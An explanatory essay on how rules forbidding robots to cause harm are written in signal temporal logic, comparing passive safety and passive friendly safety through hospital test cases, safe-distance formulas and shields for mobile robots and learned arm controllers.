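# Indirect causation and intervening people in rules that forbid robots to cause harm

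## Four test cases and the language used to prohibit harm

Roboticists usually write a rule against harm as a condition on the robot's *trajectory*, the record over time of the positions, speeds and other physical quantities of the robot and its surroundings. For example, "never strike a person" becomes a minimum distance between the robot and any person, which a computer can check many times a second.

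Harm can also be indirect. A robot may push an object that hits someone or block the way out of a room, and sometimes the injury also depends on how the person reacts. Courts and philosophers have long debated whether people cause injuries of this kind. An engineer needs to decide in advance whether a robot does, in a form that a controller can compute.

Four invented cases, all with the same wheeled delivery robot in a hospital, bring out where the possible answers differ.

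1. The robot shoves a loaded cart out of its way. The cart, 1 m long, rolls 4 m down the corridor and breaks a visitor's ankle. The robot stopped right after the shove and is 5 m from her when the cart arrives.
2. The robot stops in the only doorway of a storeroom. A fire starts inside, and the smoke overcomes a porter 2 m short of the robot.
3. The robot has been standing by a corridor wall for a minute. A nurse who is reading his phone walks into it at 1.4 m/s, falls and breaks a wrist.
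4. The robot comes fast round a corner in the loading bay and stops half a metre from a driver. She jumps back, into the path of a forklift truck.

Specialists already worry about the third case. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) ask what a robot can do to remain "safe" when somebody runs into it while it is stationary and behaving correctly. They count this among the points where defining safety becomes a philosophical problem.

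*Expectable Motion Unit* (Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment relevant to the fourth case. The team gave 29 people a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved nearby. The arm then approached to within 0 to 25 cm of the tablet, at 0.25 m/s in one set of trials and at 0.55 to 1 m/s in another. Two coders searched the video for signs of startle and surprise, which ranged from a rapid eyeblink to an evasive movement of the trunk. The team used the counts to build a speed limiter, which prevented involuntary movement in five cases out of six in a later trial. The experiment is decent evidence that a robot can startle people at speeds that would not injure them, but it does not show how often a startled person steps into danger.

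### Signal temporal logic

The usual language for conditions on motion is signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004). A *signal* is a quantity that has a value at every moment, such as the distance d, in metres, between the robot and the nearest person. A *predicate* is a yes-or-no condition on signals at a single moment, such as d > 0.5.

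Operators then specify when the predicate must hold. "Always", written G, requires the condition at every moment of an interval. "Eventually", written F, requires it at one or more moments. A time bound limits the interval, so G≤3 (d > 0.5) means that the distance stays above half a metre for the next three seconds. "Until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true, and logicians define the other two operators from it. The ordinary words "and", "or" and "not" combine formulas.

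A typical robot task in *STL-GCS* (2026) combines both operators by requiring the robot to always remain safe up to some final time T and to reach its goal within 10 seconds, written G≤T (safe) and F≤10 (goal). Operators can also be nested. Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* gives an example from electronics in which a signal must fall below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay there for at least 300. A rule for an emergency stop button has the same structure if it requires that whenever somebody presses the button, the robot's speed drops below 0.1 m/s within 2 s and stays there for the next 30 s.

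A formula is true or false of a trajectory, but it also has a *robustness*, a signed margin that is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative when the trajectory violates it. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) explain how to compute it in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*. The margin of d > 0.5 at one moment is d − 0.5. "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two margins. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

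Suppose five distance readings, taken a second apart, are 2.0, 1.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.5 m. For "always d > 0.5", the margins are 1.5, 0.7, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 m, so the robustness is 0.2 m. For "eventually d > 1", the largest margin is 1.0 m. The two formulas joined by "and" have a robustness of 0.2 m.

The margin by which a signal satisfies a rule matters because sensors and motors are imprecise. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) shows two signals that satisfy the same rule. One barely satisfies it, and a little random noise is enough to make it fail.

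In a long record, however, robustness may not reflect what happens after a violation. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle whose speed must always stay below 10. Once its speed peaks at 15, the robustness is −5, and it stays at −5 after the vehicle slows down because "always" takes the minimum over the record. The paper proposes a "causation monitor", which identifies the instants in the record that make the formula false. Despite its name, the monitor does not identify who or what caused an injury.

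STL is still in everyday use, including for robots that run on large learned models. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) uses it to state these robots' operating constraints.

### From a formula to a robot that obeys it

To obey a formula about the next few seconds, a robot needs a model of how things will move. A *hybrid system* is a model that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion described by differential equations. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) model a robot and the moving obstacles around it as a hybrid system, and prove their safety results for all values of the speed and braking limits at once. For example, suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s decides every 0.1 s whether to drive on or to brake, and brakes at 1 m/s². If it decides to drive on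 and then has to brake at the next opportunity, it travels 0.1 m before the brakes engage and 0.5 m afterwards, stopping after 1.1 s and 0.6 m in total.

The person also moves during those 1.1 s. A *reachable set* contains all states that a robot, person or object could occupy within a given time under stated limits. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) gives 1.6 m/s as an example of a top speed for every part of the human body. At that speed, a hand could be anywhere within 1.76 m of its current position by the time the robot stops. Nobody can compute the exact set in general, so the engineers compute a larger one that is certain to contain it.

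A *shield* is a component that checks each action a controller proposes and replaces any that could lead to a forbidden state. In the example, the shield lets the robot drive on while the person is more than 0.6 + 1.76 = 2.36 m away, and otherwise makes it brake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to robots and programs that learn by trial and error. Their shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or corrects an unsafe choice afterwards, and both versions interfere as little as possible. The shield has to plan ahead. In their example, a car heading for a cliff must slow down long before it reaches the edge. Planning ahead requires a model of the surroundings, which may be coarse but must err on the side of caution. Thumm and colleagues plan ahead by attaching a complete braking manoeuvre to every small step of the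 robot's plan. The robot takes the step only if the step and the braking together pass the check. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

None of this machinery settles what the forbidden states should be.

### The plain prohibition

The simplest candidate is "the distance between robot and person is always greater than zero", or G (d > 0). Its robustness is the smallest distance recorded.

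| Case | Smallest distance | Robustness | G (d > 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shoved cart | 5 m | 5 | satisfied |
| 2. Blocked doorway | 2 m | 2 | satisfied |
| 3. Robot standing still | 0 m | 0 | violated |
| 4. Startled driver | 0.5 m | 0.5 | satisfied |

These results are close to the reverse of what most people would want. The three trajectories in which the robot's own movement led to an injury all satisfy the formula, the shoved cart by the widest margin, while the trajectory in which the robot did nothing violates it. Case 2 is even odder, because if the porter had reached the robot and tried to squeeze past, the trajectory would have violated the formula because of the touch, not the smoke.

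The formula is also impossible to enforce. A person walking at 1.6 m/s can catch a robot whose top speed is 1 m/s. Mitsch and colleagues observe that a robot can avoid all collisions only if others act sensibly and, for instance, do not run into it when it has stopped in a corner. Designers of real shields therefore promise less, and many guarantee only passive safety, which means that the robot is at rest whenever a collision occurs.

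### Limits on the force of contact

An obvious fix is to permit gentle contact and forbid hard contact, as industry has done for a decade. In 2016, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set limits on the force and pressure that a robot may exert on a human body. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of the robot standard ISO 10218-2 incorporated the entire specification, including tables of pain thresholds for 29 body regions. The standard distinguishes clamping, where the body part cannot recoil, from a brief impact, where it can.

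Zanella and colleagues trace the thresholds to a study in Mainz that measured where pain begins in 100 healthy adults, and they reconstruct the step from a tolerable force to a permissible speed. The robot and the body part are two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them that represents the tissue. If they meet at a relative speed v, then at maximum compression both move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R v / (m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy lost by then is ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H), and it is stored in the spring. A spring under a force F stores F²/2k, so if F is the largest tolerable force, setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed, F / √(kμ). For example, a robot arm with an effective mass of 3 kg and a hand of 1 kg give a μ of 0.75 kg. With a stiffness of 30,000 N/m and a tolerable force of 150 N (round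 numbers, for illustration), the limit is 1 m/s.

The prohibition now reads "always, either the distance exceeds zero or the contact stays below the limit". Thumm and colleagues enforce a rule of this form, which requires that at every moment either the places the robot and the body part could occupy do not overlap, or the robot's kinetic energy is below the injury threshold for that body part. The draft of the 2025 standard contains a cruder option, which treats any contact as safe while the robot moves slower than 0.25 m/s. They reject it because a heavy robot exceeds the force limits even below that speed.

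This is a better rule about how hard a robot may press on people, but it changes nothing in cases 1, 2 and 4. The robot never touches the visitor, the porter or the driver, so the first half of the condition is always met and the limit never applies.

In case 3 the result depends on which quantity the engineer chose to limit. A standing robot has no kinetic energy, so it passes a limit on its own energy or speed. It may still fail a limit on force, because the model uses only the relative speed of the two bodies, regardless of which one was moving. If the robot weighs 100 kg and 40 kg of the nurse's body takes part in the impact, the spring absorbs 28 joules, the same as if the robot had rolled into a motionless nurse at 1.4 m/s.

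### What a condition on motion leaves out

Adding more predicates will not close the gap. STL can describe carts, doorways and forklifts. Tumova and colleagues point out that a basic statement in such a logic may describe the surroundings, such as whether a cup is on the table, so its truth can change when a person moves the cup. An engineer could add "always, the distance between any cart and any person exceeds zero". The trajectory in case 1 would violate this rule, but so would one in which a careless orderly pushed the cart into someone while the robot was charging in the basement. The formula identifies the injury but not whether the robot contributed to it.

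Lawyers' standard first tool for that part is the *but-for test*, which an action passes if the injury would not have occurred without it. Without the robot's shove, the cart would have stayed still instead of travelling 4 m, and the visitor's ankle would be intact, so the shove passes. So do the stop in the doorway and the rush round the corner. Unfortunately, the standing robot also passes, if standing there counts as an action, since the nurse would otherwise have walked on. The hospital's decision to buy the robot passes in all four cases. The test can also exclude actions that should count. Suppose two robots push the cart at once, each with 100 N, when 60 N would have been enough to send it into the visitor. If either robot had not pushed, the ankle would still have broken, so neither push passes.

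There is also a technical obstacle to expressing the but-for test in STL. STL belongs to the family of linear logics, whose formulas Tumova and colleagues describe as statements about individual sequences of events. An STL formula is evaluated on one trajectory, and the result is a verdict or a margin. The but-for test needs two trajectories, the real one and one in which the robot did something else, and somebody has to choose the second.

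What, then, must an engineer add to a condition on motion before a violation means that the robot did the harm? Five views compete.

1. A robot that is standing still at the moment of collision has not done the harm.
2. Standing still is not enough, and the robot must also leave other people room to avoid it.
3. The harm belongs to whichever party broke a rule of conduct, such as a rule about right of way.
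4. The robot answers for harm only while its assumptions about people hold, for instance that nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s.
5. The robot did the harm if its action was an actual cause of the injury, in a sense that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined with structural equations to mend the but-for test.

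## First view: a robot that is standing still has not done the harm

The first view starts from passive safety, the promise that the robot will be at rest whenever a collision occurs. On this view, a robot that was moving when it touched somebody struck them. Otherwise the person struck the robot, and the robot did nothing to them.

In signal temporal logic the rule is G (v = 0 or d > 0), where v is the robot's speed and d is its distance from the nearest person. This adds only "v = 0 or" to the plain prohibition, but the trajectory in which the nurse walks into the parked robot now satisfies the rule, as most people would want. The trajectories with the shoved cart, the blocked doorway and the startled driver already satisfied the stricter prohibition, so they satisfy this one too. On the first view, then, the robot did no harm in any of the four cases.

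That is a lot to accept, but there are good reasons for the view, and most of the verified methods in this field support it.

### From inevitable collisions to braking in time

A collision can become unavoidable before a robot touches anything. Fraichard and Asama named this condition in *Inevitable collision states* (2004). An inevitable collision state is one from which a collision eventually occurs no matter what trajectory the robot follows. For example, a robot that travels at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop, so it will hit a wall that is 0.2 m away and too wide to steer around. At 2 m/s it needs 1 m to stop. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook on planning, illustrates how the set of such states grows with the square of the speed.

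Keeping a robot out of these states is feasible when the obstacles are walls, but with people the robot would have to know where they are going. *Inevitable Collision States: a Probabilistic Perspective* points out that the future trajectories of real obstacles are generally unknown and can only be estimated, so it puts probabilities into the definition of an inevitable collision state. The alternative, assuming the worst about everybody, is too pessimistic to be useful. A faster person can always catch the robot, so nearly every state of a slow robot in an open room would count as an inevitable collision state.

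A weaker guarantee, passive safety, avoids both problems. Mitsch and colleagues credit it to Maček and colleagues (2009), along with a friendlier version that leaves the other party room to stop. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi then built a navigation method on passive safety in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*. Their robot sees only part of its surroundings and knows nothing about them in advance. They concede that nobody can rule out collisions under these conditions.

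They changed the definition to match. A *braking* inevitable collision state is one from which every braking manoeuvre leads to a collision before the robot has stopped. Their method, PASSAVOID, avoids these states. The robot now has to look ahead only until it has stopped. This helps because nobody can predict where a nurse will be in a minute, but in the half-second that the robot needs to brake from 1 m/s, a nurse who walks at up to 1.5 m/s can move at most 0.75 m.

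### The safe distance

Mitsch and colleagues say a robot is passively safe if, whenever its speed v is not zero, its distance d to every obstacle is positive. This is logically the same as "v = 0 or d > 0". To guarantee passive safety, the controller needs a rule for how far away a person must be before the robot may speed up.

The robot travels at speed v and brakes with deceleration b. Its greatest acceleration is A, the longest time between two of its decisions is ε, and the top speed of any person is V. Suppose the robot decides to accelerate just as somebody starts walking straight towards it.

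Until the next decision, the robot covers vε + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε. If it then brakes, it needs another (v + Aε)/b seconds and (v + Aε)²/(2b) metres. The person keeps walking throughout and covers V(ε + (v + Aε)/b). Adding the three distances and regrouping them gives the formula that Mitsch and colleagues use:

v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)(A·ε²/2 + ε(v + V))

The first term is the distance the robot needs to brake from its present speed, and the second is how far the person walks during that braking. The third is the distance added by the delay, during which the robot and the person both move and the robot gains speed. The factor A/b + 1 accounts for the extra braking that the gained speed requires.

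Take v = 1 m/s, b = 2 m/s², V = 1.5 m/s, A = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s.

| Part of the formula | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v²/(2b) | robot brakes from 1 m/s | 0.25 m |
| V·v/b | person walks meanwhile | 0.75 m |
| (A/b + 1)(A·ε²/2 + εv) | robot's extra travel because of the delay | 0.1575 m |
| (A/b + 1)εV | person's extra travel because of the delay | 0.225 m |
| Sum | | 1.3825 m |

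The robot may accelerate only while everybody is more than about 1.38 m away. The person's walking accounts for 0.975 m of this, or 70%, so better brakes help mainly by giving people less time to approach before the robot stops. If a wet floor halves the braking to 1 m/s², the safe distance rises to 2.51 m.

Rodrigues da Silva, Silva and colleagues (2016), in *SafeGuardPF*, solve the formula for v to find the highest speed at which a robot may still accelerate, given the distance to the nearest obstacle. With the numbers above, their version permits 1.49 m/s when the nearest person is 3 m away and 0.47 m/s at 1 m. A robot at rest may not start moving if somebody is within 0.33 m. Their controller drives as fast as this limit allows. It steers by adding a pull towards the goal to a push away from the obstacle, and the push points in the direction in which the permitted speed rises fastest.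 The team ran it in simulation and on a Pioneer P3-AT, a wheeled research robot.

### What the proof establishes

The derivation covers one decision and one person walking in a straight line, but a robot makes many decisions and turns. Mitsch and colleagues wrote the robot, its controller and an obstacle as a single program that repeats any number of times. In each round, the obstacle may move in any direction at any speed up to V. The robot may always brake, and if it has stopped, it may stay where it is. It may accelerate along a new curve only if the obstacle is further away than the safe distance. Both then move for at most ε seconds before the next round begins. Because the program allows any obstacle in any round, a proof about one obstacle covers them all.

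KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, verified that if the robot starts at rest, it is never moving when its distance to an obstacle is zero, in any run of this program. The proof relies on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every round preserves. The invariant is that while the robot is driving, its distance to the obstacle exceeds v²/(2b) + V·v/b, which leaves it enough room to brake.

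Braking preserves the invariant. After t seconds of braking, the robot has covered vt − bt²/2 and the person at most Vt. Because the robot is now slower, the distance that the invariant requires has shrunk by exactly the sum of the two. Accelerating also preserves the invariant, because the third term of the safe distance already allows for the acceleration. In the example, the gap starts at just over 1.3825 m. After accelerating for 0.1 s, the robot has covered 0.105 m and the person 0.15 m, which leaves just over 1.1275 m. At its new speed of 1.1 m/s, the robot requires 0.3025 m for its own braking and 0.825 m for the person, a total of 1.1275 m.

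However the robot steers, it stays inside a square around its earlier position whose half-width is the distance it has driven, so the straight-line calculation also covers circles, spirals and turns on the spot. The controller is somewhat overcautious because it measures distance as the larger of the separations along two fixed axes. A person 1.2 m away along each axis counts as 1.2 m away, although the direct distance is 1.70 m. Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues instead divide the direct distance by √2 to stay within the theorem, so in the example they would require 1.96 m in every direction.

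The proof is about a model, and Mitsch and colleagues say that formal verification can rule out errors in a model but cannot show that the model is realistic. The theorem applies only when nobody moves faster than V, the controller never takes longer than ε, the brakes achieve at least b on the floor in question, and the sensors report the nearest obstacle where it actually is. Further theorems in the same paper relax the last condition by allowing for errors in measured position and speed. An engineer can also choose pessimistic values for V, ε and b, since the proof holds for all of them. The team describes how to turn the proofs into monitors that run on the real robot and check whether it still behaves as the model assumes.

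### The case for treating rest as innocence

There is a better argument for passive safety than that engineers must compromise because the real goal is out of reach. Mitsch and colleagues observe that if every moving robot and obstacle were passively safe, there would be no collisions. A collision needs at least one moving party, and the rule requires each moving party to keep its distance from everyone else. If a robot follows the rule and a collision still happens, someone else has fallen short of a standard that would have prevented it, and it seems reasonable to say that the harm is theirs.

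The robot also needs to know very little about people to follow this rule. They can change direction instantly, ignore the robot or chase it, and the guarantee still holds as long as their speed stays below V. If the rule depended on people's intentions, it would be only as reliable as the robot's guesses about those intentions.

Stopping also makes a collision milder. In the contact model from the first section, the nurse who walks into the parked robot at 1.4 m/s causes an impact of 28 joules. If the robot had still been driving towards him at 1 m/s, the relative speed would have been 2.4 m/s and the impact 82 joules. Finally, an investigator can check whether the robot followed the rule from a single record of speed and distance, without having to imagine a second trajectory as the but-for test requires.

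Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues write that passive safety means "collisions cannot occur if the robot is to blame", because the robot is at rest in any collision that does occur. Nobody has proved this moral conclusion. The theorem is about speed and distance, and the conclusion also needs the premise that a robot at rest is not to blame. That premise is plausible for a robot that has been standing by a wall for a minute, but Mitsch and colleagues do not accept it in general, because a robot can also stop where nobody has room to avoid it.

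### Stopping manoeuvres for arms and learned controllers

It is harder to protect people from a robot arm than from a cart, because the arm has several moving links and people work within its reach. The arm may also be controlled by a neural network whose next move nobody can predict. The remedy is to leave the network unchanged and verify a stopping manoeuvre for each proposed movement.

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a shield of this kind for an arm that learns by trial and error. The learning program chooses a new target posture every 200 ms. A hand moving at 2 m/s travels 40 cm in that time, which is too far for safety, so the shield runs separately every 4 ms. It encloses each link of the arm and each part of the human body in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, large enough to contain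 every position that part could reach before the arm has stopped. If no arm capsule overlaps a human one, the arm continues. Otherwise it brakes along the path it was already following. The guarantee follows as it did for the wheeled robot, because the arm starts at rest and the shield approves a step only if it has also approved a way to stop afterward.

They tested it in simulation, using motion-capture recordings of a person who walks up to a workbench and uses a wrench. When the arm had to reach random targets, the unshielded version hit the person while moving in about 20% of the trials, and the shielded version never did. Both reached the target about 65% of the time. In a second experiment, the person stood in the direct path. The shielded arm learned to go around, but the unshielded arm never did and was still colliding in about a quarter of the trials late in training.

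About 10% of the trials with random targets ended with the person walking into the stopped arm, which Thumm and Althoff call a "safe collision". A robot can therefore keep its guarantee and still be in many collisions. The recorded person could not see the arm, so the 10% figure is not an estimate of how often real workers would walk into it.

The same approach now works on real arms with newer kinds of controllers. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) applies it to diffusion policies, which learn from human demonstrations and generate a sequence of movements at a time by refining random noise. In one task, a Franka arm put red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table, and the arm had to be at rest before any contact was possible. Without the filter, the arm broke this rule in 67% of time steps, meaning that it was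 moving when the person could have reached it, not that it hit anybody. With the filter, there were no violations in 30 runs, and the arm completed the task in 80% of them, compared with 77% without it.

These controllers do better when the arm brakes along its planned path than when it swerves. Römer and colleagues also tried a popular filter that pushes the arm away from people, and success on the same task fell to 43%. The swerves took the arm into positions that were not in the demonstrations, and the network often failed to recover. An arm that only slows down keeps giving the network familiar inputs, particularly since those inputs do not include the arm's speed. Passive safety therefore reduces a learned controller's task success less than one might fear, at least when the person soon moves out of the way.

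Stopping the robot holds up its work more when people stay close. Thumm and colleagues had an arm move back and forth over a table while people stacked blocks and assembled parts beside it. With a shield that always stopped the arm before contact, it covered 56% of the path it would have covered unhindered. With their own shield, which permits contact below an energy limit, it covered 94%. They were testing their own method against an older one, but the gap is large, and it explains why makers of collaborative robots are tempted to stop requiring a full stop before contact.

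### Where the guarantee gives out

Some failures happen because a number in the formula is wrong. Suppose the robot in the worked example takes 0.3 s to detect a person and react, instead of the 0.1 s its designers assumed. The safe distance should have been 2.19 m. If the robot accelerates when a person is 1.38 m away and walking towards it, it is still moving at 0.84 m/s when they collide. No distance is safe if the delay has no bound, but a designer who knows the delay can include it in the formula. Thumm and colleagues do this with a bound on how late and how inaccurate their measurements of the human body can be.

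A robot with blind spots may not notice a person behind it until they make contact. Mitsch and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property, passive orientation safety, under which a moving robot is not at fault if the obstacle was outside its field of view and the robot stayed within the area it had observed. Standing robots were already excused, and this property also excuses some moving ones, so a robot that is moving when a collision happens is not always at fault.

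People may also move faster than V. If somebody runs at the example robot at 3 m/s from 1.38 m away, the robot brakes from 1.1 m/s but is still moving at 0.59 m/s when they collide, so the promise is broken. Specialists disagree on the right bound. Thumm and Althoff assume that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s, while Thumm and colleagues assume a limit of 1.6 m/s, though both cite the same standard, ISO 13855. A worker who reaches out at 1.8 m/s would exceed only the second shield's limit.

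A deeper problem is that some robots cannot hold still. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the shield for arms to other robots, provided that from any state the robot can reach one in which it will stay safe indefinitely. For a wheeled robot on a level floor, standing still is such a state. But a two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance and falls over if it loses power, and a drone has to run its motors to hover. If either falls on somebody, it is moving on contact, and braking harder would not have helped. A manoeuvre that brings these robots to rest is therefore much weaker proof of safety, because staying at rest takes continuous control, which can fail.

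The last limit affects even a robot that can hold perfectly still. An arm can press a hand against a table without moving, and because its speed is zero, the trajectory satisfies the formula for as long as the arm keeps pressing. Contact is far more dangerous when the hand is trapped. For an edged tool touching a hand, Thumm and colleagues allow 0.375 joules if the hand is free to recoil and only 0.02 joules if it is not. Their shield treats clamping as possible when, for instance, an arm link moves towards the table and the gap could become narrower than the body part. But the shield limits only the initial impact. They leave the lasting pressure to a separate system, which in their tests used a force sensor on the arm and reacted within 100 ms. Passive safety cannot replace that system, because the arm has to move while still touching the hand to release it, and G (v = 0 or d > 0) forbids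 movement during contact.

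## Second view: the robot must leave other people room to avoid it

Suppose a porter is pushing a bed down a corridor at 1.5 m/s, and the delivery robot rolls out of a side room and stops 0.4 m in front of him. The robot is at rest when the bed hits it, so on the first view the porter struck the robot. Few people would agree, because he could not have stopped in 0.4 m and the robot put him in that position.

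Mitsch and colleagues raise this objection to their own theorem. They write that passive safety still allows a robot to "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places", where the other party can no longer prevent a collision. The second view therefore still requires the robot to be at rest in any collision, but also requires that the other party had room to stop first. Roboticists call this passive friendly safety.

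### A car on the railway track

Maček, Vasquez and colleagues named passive friendly safety in a workshop paper, *Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Environments* (2008), and defined it in *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (2009). They were building the navigation system of a self-driving passenger car. They point out that passive safety allows the car to drive onto a railway track to reach its goal, because the car would have time to stop before a train hit it, even though the train may be unable to stop in time however hard it brakes.

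Their definition requires the car to have a braking manoeuvre that is free of collisions until the car has stopped, as for passive safety, and then remains so for the maximum braking time of the moving objects around it.

For example, a person who walks at 1.5 m/s and slows down at 2 m/s² needs 0.75 s to stop. At full walking speed they would cover 1.125 m in that time, so the robot must stop at least that far away. A person who starts slowing down immediately needs only half that distance, 0.5625 m. The other half covers a reaction delay of up to 0.375 s, which the definition does not otherwise include. Maček and colleagues call the definition conservative and suggest refining it for the particular objects that would hit the car.

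They also say it presupposes that the other parties are "friendly", meaning that they try to avoid collisions, and that the car knows something about how those parties move.

### The extra distance

Mitsch and colleagues turn the idea into a distance and give the reaction delay its own term. They assume that the other party can brake with a deceleration of at least b_o and reacts within a time τ. In the worst case, somebody walks at the top speed V for the whole of τ and only then starts to brake. The controller adds the distance this takes to the safe distance for passive safety:

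V²/(2b_o) + τ·V

With V = 1.5 m/s, b_o = 2 m/s² and τ = 0.5 s, braking takes 0.5625 m and the delay adds 0.75 m, for a total of 1.3125 m. This raises the robot's safe distance in the earlier example from about 1.38 m to about 2.70 m.

Suppose this robot starts to accelerate when a person is just over 2.695 m away and walking straight towards it. By the time the robot has braked to a stop, the gap has shrunk by the 1.3825 m that passive safety allows for, to just over 1.3125 m. The person walks on for another half second, then slows to a stop just short of the robot. Under passive safety alone, the gap could have been almost zero by the time the robot stopped.

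The safe distance depends heavily on who or what is approaching. If the porter can slow his bed at only 0.5 m/s², he needs 2.25 m to brake instead of 0.5625 m, and the robot needs a safe distance of 4.38 m.

Mitsch and colleagues blame the other party if it has enough room to stop and decides not to. So on the second view, the robot that had been standing by the wall for a minute is still not to blame when the nurse walks into it.

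### A claim about what somebody could have done

Passive safety is a statement about every run of the model. Passive friendly safety also needs a statement that at least one run exists, because it is about what the other party could do. Mitsch and colleagues use a logic that has a symbol for each. Square brackets around a program mean that a condition holds after every run of it, and angle brackets mean that the condition holds after at least one. With v_o for the other party's speed, the core of their guarantee is:

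(v = 0 and d > V²/(2b_o) + τ·V and 0 ≤ v_o ≤ V) → ⟨obstacle⟩ (d > 0 and v_o = 0)

If the robot is at rest, the gap is large enough and the other party is moving no faster than V, then the other party can stop without touching the robot, though the formula does not imply that they will.

The program called "obstacle" describes how the other party can move. In the model behind the passive safety theorem, an obstacle can change its speed instantly, so it could always avoid a collision by stopping, and the new claim would be trivial. Mitsch and colleagues therefore substitute an obstacle that has to accelerate and brake. Their printed program still sets no limit on how hard it can brake, so the realistic limit comes from the required gap, which is calculated using b_o and τ. One printed version of the condition requires this gap at all times, which is too strict because anybody can walk up to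 a parked robot. A sensible condition would require the gap at the moment the robot comes to rest.

Signal temporal logic cannot directly express the claim that a person had some way to avoid the robot, because each formula applies to one trajectory at a time. Suppose two porters hit the stopped robot with identical records of speed and distance. One was pushing an empty trolley and could have stopped, while the other was pushing a loaded bed and could not. The robot left room only for the first porter, but any formula about speed and distance gives the same result for both, because the records don't include the other trajectories each porter could have taken.

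An engineer can get around this by working out in advance which states leave the other party a way to avoid the robot. Once b_o, τ and V are fixed, the answer depends only on the current state, so it can serve as an ordinary predicate. For people who walk straight at the robot, the rule becomes:

G (v = 0 or d > 1.3125)

This is the first view's formula with a larger number in place of zero. A robot that keeps the gap while it moves still has it when it stops, and it does not break the rule if somebody approaches later. The formula is somewhat stricter than necessary, because a robot that passes within a metre of a person violates it even if it stops far away.

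Because people also turn, the predicate has to be a set of positions instead of a single distance. Liu, Roehm and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments*, show that using such sets can take little computation. They computed a pedestrian's reachable sets in advance, for starting velocities in steps of 0.1 m/s, and stored them in a 14 MB table. While driving, the controller looks up each pedestrian's sets and runs the same kind of stopping check as the shields for robot arms.

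Liu and colleagues built their table for passive safety. A table for the friendly version would need different sets, containing the positions a person passes through while reacting late and then braking. If the robot stops outside such a set, the person can avoid a collision by braking, which provides the collision-free run that the friendly version requires. This test is cautious, because a person might still be able to step aside when the robot stops inside the set.

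### What the robot has to assume about people

Industrial standards use simpler assumptions about how people move. According to Liu and colleagues, ISO 3691-4 assumes that people will always stop, while ISO 13855 and ISO 13482 assume that they always move at full speed. Passive friendly safety combines the two by assuming that a person moves at full speed until they react and then brakes.

The second half is harder to justify from data. Liu and colleagues tested their pedestrian model on video of 420 people in a Zurich street. The model assumes that nobody walks faster than 2 m/s or accelerates by more than 0.6 m/s². In 98.8% of 20,084 test cases, the pedestrian stayed inside the predicted set over a 1.6 s horizon. Most of the failures occurred because people moved faster than the model assumes.

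This is good evidence for passive safety, where the robot needs an upper limit on what people do. But passive friendly safety needs a lower limit on what they *can* do, and watching people stroll does not show how hard they can stop. An engineer who cautiously used 0.6 m/s² for b_o would need a safe distance of 4.01 m. The 2 m/s² assumed in the worked example may be wrong for somebody with a walking frame.

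The reaction time is even less certain. Mitsch and colleagues say that their guarantee covers people who come round corners without looking, as long as they try to stop when they see the robot. But a nurse walking at 1.4 m/s who looks up from his phone only after 3 s has already covered 4.2 m, and no value of τ covers a person who never looks up. On the second view, such people are responsible for their own injuries, even predictable ones. A hospital that knows its staff read while walking might reasonably want a stricter rule for its robots.

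### The cost in space and progress

The table applies Mitsch and colleagues' two formulas to the example robot.

| | Passive safety | Passive friendly safety |
|---|---|---|
| Distance needed to accelerate from 1 m/s | 1.38 m | 2.70 m |
| Distance needed to set off from rest | 0.23 m | 1.55 m |
| Highest speed at which the robot may still accelerate with a person 2 m away | 1.41 m/s | 0.45 m/s |

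The robot may accelerate from 1 m/s only when a certain square is free of people, and the area of that square grows from 7.6 to 29 m². A robot in a corridor 2 m wide could not set off while anybody was walking past it.

Caution slows a robot even without the extra room. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, a robot crossed a hall with 25 or 60 pedestrians. In one difficult situation, a robot with a fixed safety zone averaged 0.27 m/s, compared with 0.92 m/s for a robot that used the table of reachable sets. The simulated robot knew everybody's position to within 0.1 m, which is optimistic for real sensors. The large difference suggests that the robot loses speed less from having to stop in time than from assuming that everyone might run straight at it. A friendly robot could also save space by using people's actual speeds.

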